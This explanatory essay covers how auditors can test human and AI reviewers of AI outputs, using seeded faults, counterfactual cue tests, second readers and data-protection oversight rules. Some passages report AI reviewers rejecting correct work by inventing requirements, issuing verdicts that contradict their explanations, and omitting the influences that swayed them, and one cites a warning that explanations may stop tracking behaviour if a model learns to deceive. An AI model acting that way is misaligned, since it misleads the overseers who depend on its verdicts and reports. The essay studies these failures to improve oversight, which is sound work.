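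An explanation is most useful for training when it points to an error that someone else can check. Instead of asking annotators why they disliked an answer, a form could ask them to mark the false sentence and link to a source that contradicts it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* suggests giving annotators tools that show them the relevant passages of cited sources, which would make finding this evidence quicker. An annotator asked to mark errors in the answer about Lucifer would have had to check whether Lucifer is a planet before calling the answer accurate. This method would still miss faults that are hard to locate, such as misleading emphasis, so developers would also need overall comparisons and some criteria they never use in training.

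## Reviewers' explanations as audit evidence

An auditor of AI oversight has to judge whether reviewers catch the faults in an AI system's outputs. The auditor samples cases to form an opinion of how well a process works. An audit does not aim to find every error, as Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*. Reviewers' explanations are therefore useful if they help the auditor predict how reviewers will handle cases outside the sample.

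### Claims about the answer and claims about the reviewer

Suppose an airline's AI assistant tells a customer that section 4 of the refund policy allows refunds within 30 days, when section 4 says 14. A reviewer rejects the answer and writes, "I rejected this because section 4 says 14 days." This explanation contains a fault claim, that the answer is wrong at a particular place, and a motive claim, that the reviewer rejected it because of that error. Anyone with the policy can check the fault claim, but reading the policy can't confirm the motive claim, which is about the reviewer.

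Another reviewer approves the same answer because "it is clear and cites the right section". Both parts of that reason are true, but the answer is wrong. The auditor can't tell from the explanation whether this reviewer misread section 4 or never opened it.

Approvals are harder to audit than rejections. One real fault can justify a rejection, but an approval implies that the answer has no serious faults, which no single observation can confirm. The second reviewer's explanation would have been more useful if it had recorded a check, such as "section 4 gives the limit as 30 days". An auditor who opened the policy would then have found the mistake immediately.

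| Audit question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this answer faulty? | A fault claim, once someone has checked it |
| Can this reviewer find such faults? | Fault claims on many cases with known answers |
| Did something improper sway the verdict? | A test that changes the suspected influence |
| How will the reviewer judge the next answer? | Past verdicts, plus motive claims that have passed a test |

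### Seeded items

An auditor can test whether reviewers find faults by mixing test answers into their normal work. The auditor takes answers that experts have verified, plants one fault in some of them, records its location and leaves the rest unchanged. Reviewers judge all the answers without knowing which are tests. The auditor counts a fault as caught only if the reviewer's explanation names it.

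That last condition matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty item for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each piece of code had a correct and a faulty version, and the models saw one version at a time. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty versions but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

The unchanged answers show how often reviewers object to good work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes one clean copy of each scientific paper for this purpose, alongside three copies with planted errors of varying severity. *To Err Is Human* (2025) instead measured false alarms by having people check all 316 possible mistakes that an AI system had flagged in 60 published papers. The study also planted 90 mistakes in other papers to estimate how many the system missed.

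Suppose reviewers correctly name 80 of 100 seeded faults. The standard error of that result is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for percentages, gives 71% to 87%. An auditor who needs reviewers to catch at least 75% of faults therefore can't be confident that they do. Even if they had named all 100, they might still miss about 3% of such faults in the long run.

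This interval reflects only chance variation and assumes the 100 results are independent. If ten reviewers judged ten faults each and some reviewers were much better than others, the true uncertainty about the whole workforce would be larger. The interval also applies only to faults like the ones the auditor planted.

We can't tell from seeded items why a reviewer rejected a message. A reviewer who points out that the refund period is wrong has found that error, but may have rejected the message for another reason.

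### Why real faults may be harder to find

People who plant faults tend to choose ones that are easy to define, according to research that Aurigemma and Panko review. They may also fail to think of mistakes that happen naturally. It is hard to deliberately reproduce an error that someone else made without noticing.

Mahmud compared planted and natural faults in the same 42 chip designs. The natural faults came from AI systems' failed attempts to write the code, and the planted ones were small automatic changes, such as swapping one operator for another. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that natural faults are harder to spot because they sit in code that an AI system wrote to look right, while a planted fault changes one visible symbol. A false claim in a fluent AI answer may be hard to spot for the same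 reason.

Planted errors can be hard to find, though. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI systems found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the task harder, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Human experts can do poorly too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found, on average, about three of the nine major errors planted in each paper.

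People and software also differ in how well they find natural faults compared with planted ones. Aurigemma and Panko had students inspect spreadsheets that other students had built, containing 97 natural errors. The students found 56%, similar to people's results with planted errors. Two software tools usefully flagged at most five of the 97, although similar tools had caught up to 84% of planted errors in an earlier study. Most of the natural errors came from a mistaken plan, such as a misunderstanding of the accounting, and left nothing unusual in the spreadsheet for the software to detect.

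An auditor who assumes that seeded and real faults are equally easy to catch can badly underestimate how many faults remain. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the seeded faults and find 40 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were 50 and they missed 10. But if they catch only half of the real faults, there were 80 and they missed 40. To reduce this risk, auditors can base seeded items on mistakes the AI system has made, including omissions, and have experts thoroughly recheck some ordinary approvals.

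### Changing the cue the reviewer named

To test whether a reviewer's stated reason led to the verdict, the auditor can remove the cue the reviewer named and ask for a new verdict. In the airline example, the auditor changes 30 days to 14, leaves everything else alone, and sends the answer back to the same reviewer a few weeks later. If the reviewer still rejects it, the wrong number was not necessary for the rejection.

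The original explanation might still have been honest. If the answer was also insulting, the reviewer had two good reasons to reject it, and correcting the wrong number leaves the insult in place. The auditor can check this by making one version with only the wrong number, another with only the insult and a third with neither.

A changed verdict is also ambiguous because, like the annotators who repeated their comparisons, reviewers may judge identical material differently on another day. The auditor therefore needs to resubmit some answers unchanged. If reviewers reverse 60% of their rejections after the fault they named is removed, and 25% when the answer is unchanged, removing the fault accounts for about 35 of the 60 percentage points.

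This test covers only cues that reviewers mention. To look for hidden influences, the auditor can add something that should not matter, such as a note that a manager liked the answer, then record whether it changed the verdict and whether the explanation mentioned it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used this method on AI models and calculated the correlation between influence and mention. Here is a made-up set of 100 cases.

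| Effect of the added cue | Explanation mentions it | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the verdict | 40 | 10 |
| Did not change the verdict | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.60.

If an auditor checked only cases where the cue changed the verdict, a reviewer who always mentions every possible influence would get a perfect score. Cases where the cue had no effect would show this habit, because the reviewer would mention the cue in those too.

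### Comparing weights and using a second reader

An auditor can also compare how much weight a reviewer says they give each feature of an answer with the weight estimated from their verdicts, as in research on self-insight. This might take 100 answers that vary separately in accuracy, length, tone and use of citations. The comparison can reveal, for example, that a reviewer who claims to care only about accuracy tends to approve long answers. It can't explain an individual verdict, and it misses any feature the auditor didn't think to vary. The estimated weights may be more useful than the comparison. If factual errors barely affect a reviewer's verdicts, the review is failing, even if the reviewer correctly says they judge by tone.

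A second reader can test whether an explanation is specific enough to check. The auditor gives the reader the explanation, the original answer and a corrected version, and asks which version the explanation describes. "Section 4 says 14 days, not 30" identifies the faulty answer, whereas "clear and cites the right section" fits both. The reader should also have the refund policy, because a confident explanation can describe a fault that doesn't exist.

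The second reader can also try to predict the reviewer's future verdicts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version of this test for AI models. A judge sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Both predictions are needed because the judge might do just as well without the explanation.

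In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised an AI judge's accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points. But the judge could decline to guess, and most of the gain came from declining less often. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer changed by −2 to +4 points. Auditors who let second readers say "I can't tell" should therefore report how often those readers answered as well as how often they were right.

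### Confidence, past accuracy and agreement

Auditors can also ask reviewers how confident they are, which takes much less work than analysing explanations. But when DePaulo and colleagues combined 18 samples from older lie-detection research, they found an average correlation of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy. People were also more confident when they judged a message truthful, whether or not it was. If people who work alongside AI reviewers behave the same way, they will be more confident when approving answers than when rejecting them, even when the answers are false.

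Confidence was more informative in the 2026 data from *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. Thirty people judged 146 emails and were right 82.1% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 80.1 when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong. The gap was still about 9 points after the researchers allowed for differences between people and between emails.

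These results are compatible because the older correlations compared people, while the phishing data compare verdicts. The phishing task also gave people much better cues than most lie detection experiments do. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* argues that confidence should correlate with accuracy wherever people can tell lies from truths at all, and finds that confident verdicts about lies are more accurate.

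However, the confidence gap in the phishing data is too small to identify most mistakes. If the confidence ratings roughly follow normal curves, a randomly chosen correct verdict would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence is therefore a modest clue, like a reader's report of having checked the sender, which raised the chance of a catch from 33% to 46%. It can help an auditor decide which verdicts to recheck first, but it isn't a substitute for rechecking.

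Past accuracy on seeded items is better evidence about a reviewer than the reviewer's explanations, provided that reviewers differ in skill and the new work resembles the test. The accuracy of Mahmud's AI reviewers ranged from 66% to 97%, so an auditor would learn a lot from their records. Smaller differences take long tests to detect. If one reviewer catches 80 of 100 seeded faults and another catches 70, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points. Past accuracy also doesn't show which of a reviewer's verdicts are wrong.

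Agreement between reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but if they have the same blind spot, both will miss the full 20% and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. When Mahmud asked three AI models for five verdicts on each item, all five matched for more than 93% of items, but taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy because the models were repeating the same mistakes.

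Litvak likewise found that running the same AI model on a paper three times revealed no additional errors. Pooling all the systems' comments raised the number caught from 71 to 93, because different systems caught different errors. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling would probably also increase. The best system alone made 512 comments on the ten papers.

High agreement can also be mostly due to chance. Mahmud had two AI judges decide whether reviewers' explanations named the real fault, and the judges agreed 93% of the time. But nearly all the explanations did name it, so two judges who each approved most explanations at random would have agreed about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

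When a reviewer rejects an answer and names a specific fault, that claim is better evidence than any of these indicators, because someone can settle the case by checking it. If the reviewer approves the answer, their record on realistic seeded items is usually more informative than their explanation of why the answer seemed fine.

### Whether AI reviewers explain themselves better

AI reviewers can be very good at identifying what is wrong with an item. When Mahmud's models correctly rejected faulty items, 94% of their explanations named the real fault. But the models also rejected 24% of the correct items, often because they misapplied a rule of the programming language or invented a requirement.

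How far an auditor can trust a rejection therefore depends on how common faults are. With Mahmud's equal mix of correct and faulty items, about 75% of rejections named a real fault. If only one item in ten were faulty and the models behaved the same, that would fall to about 29%. The best models would do much better. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, rejected fewer than 2% of correct items, so with one faulty item in ten, up to about 86% of its rejections could name a real fault. Mahmud tested no human reviewers, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would do better.

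An AI model's verdict can also depend on whether it writes its explanation first. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. One approved a faulty circuit, then explained that "The implementation is buggy." Asking for the reason before the verdict fixed all 15. Combined with an instruction to work through the code step by step, this change improved the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 points. The same instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. Auditors should compare each explanation with its verdict, because the explanation can contain a correct objection that isn't reflected in the verdict.

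AI models' claims about their own motives are harder to trust. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that when models haven't been trained to explain themselves, their explanations can consistently fail to describe the factors behind their decisions. Two recent studies tried to train models to explain their decisions more accurately.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the comparison of weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between products of a different kind, such as flats or refrigerators. For each character, they randomly assigned weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights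 the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported their weights without seeing those choices.

The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, then tested them on the other half and on new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on. The table shows the correlation between reported and estimated weights.

| Weights | Model | Before training on reports | After |
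|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Learned from examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Reports from model versions that were not trained on the characters' choices had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models' reports did not just reflect what most people would want. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' results with the best human figure, about 0.80 in Morris's study of people choosing homes.

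That comparison needs caution because Morris averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett pooled attributes from many kinds of choice. The weights could also be negative, so a model could score well just by getting their signs right. If the weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, a report that gave every attribute the right sign and the same size would have a correlation of 0.87 with them. The results show that the models' reports contained some information about their preferences, but not necessarily that the models could report precise weights.

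Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training may have taught the models to make certain choices and to describe them, without the descriptions depending on how the models decide. If so, the models' reports might not reflect later changes in their behaviour. An auditor would also need to know why a model approved a particular answer, but this study tested only general preferences between products.

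Cheah and colleagues tested individual decisions in two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They added either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to a question. Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether the addition changed a model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned the addition. They then rewarded the models for mentioning additions that had changed their answers and omitting those that had not. The correlation rose to between 0.40 and 0.54 for random words and 0.61 and 0.66 for hints.

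Other models in the study learned to predict whether an addition had changed their answer but still didn't disclose this in their explanations, so a model can apparently learn to recognise an influence without learning to mention it. The paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for recognising hints and for disclosing them, so one pair may be a reporting error.

Training on one kind of influence barely helped with the other. The highest correlation was 0.178, for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on disclosing hints. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose a user's hint will also disclose that an answer's confident tone swayed it. The training also used each model's original decisions to record which additions mattered. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to fit those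 records rather than from better disclosure.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to make AI judges less susceptible to irrelevant labels. They had five small models compare summaries that said the same thing in different words, each with a misleading label for the kind of system that wrote it. When they revealed the true labels, the models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. When the models had to quote evidence before judging and could not edit it afterwards, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time and were much more likely to call the summaries equal, which was usually the right answer. Recording evidence before the verdict might also help human reviewers, but this study did not test them.

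Auditors can run these tests far more easily on an AI reviewer than on a person. They can show the same model thousands of slightly different answers in separate conversations, so it doesn't get bored or remember the previous version. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) recommends verifying that a model's explanations follow its behaviour before using them as evidence, and warns that the explanations might stop following it if the model learns to deceive.

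### What oversight rules ask reviewers to record

Data protection law already regulates human review of automated decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job. Under European guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The review must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture".

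In a recent checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks organisations to define and document their oversight and support it with training and technical safeguards. In an earlier report, it warned that adding a person to a decision does not in itself improve the outcome (EDPS, 2025).

Draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more specific. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it requires reviewers to consider the relevant information before a decision takes effect, understand the system's limits and be able to change the outcome. They must do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Organisations should also keep clear records of how and when people were involved. An auditor can still test a sample of the reviewers' work.

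Such records can show that nobody reviewed a decision, or that the reviewer had no power to change it. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported human decisions, when often no human was meaningfully involved. The regulator's impact assessment, ICO (2026), also cites evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

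But a review can be fully documented and still be ineffective. The airline reviewer who approved the 30-day refund period could have been properly trained, read the answer before the customer did and had full authority to change it. A log of the reviewer's name, the time and the reason "cites the right section" would document human involvement, but the decision would still be wrong.

Records of working conditions can help explain such failures. The law firm DLA Piper points out that organisations using an AI system control who reviews its decisions, how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity. An auditor would have good reason to doubt that a reviewer with 20 seconds per answer opened the refund policy, whatever the reviewer wrote afterwards.

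Organisations could make the records more useful by asking reviewers for evidence that they checked. For a rejection, reviewers could mark the error and cite the source that contradicts it, as already suggested for annotators. For an approval, they would enter the source they opened and the key fact they found there. A reviewer who had to copy the refund period from section 4 would probably notice that it said 14 days. Recording this evidence would take longer than ticking a box, so it may be practical only for the most important claims.
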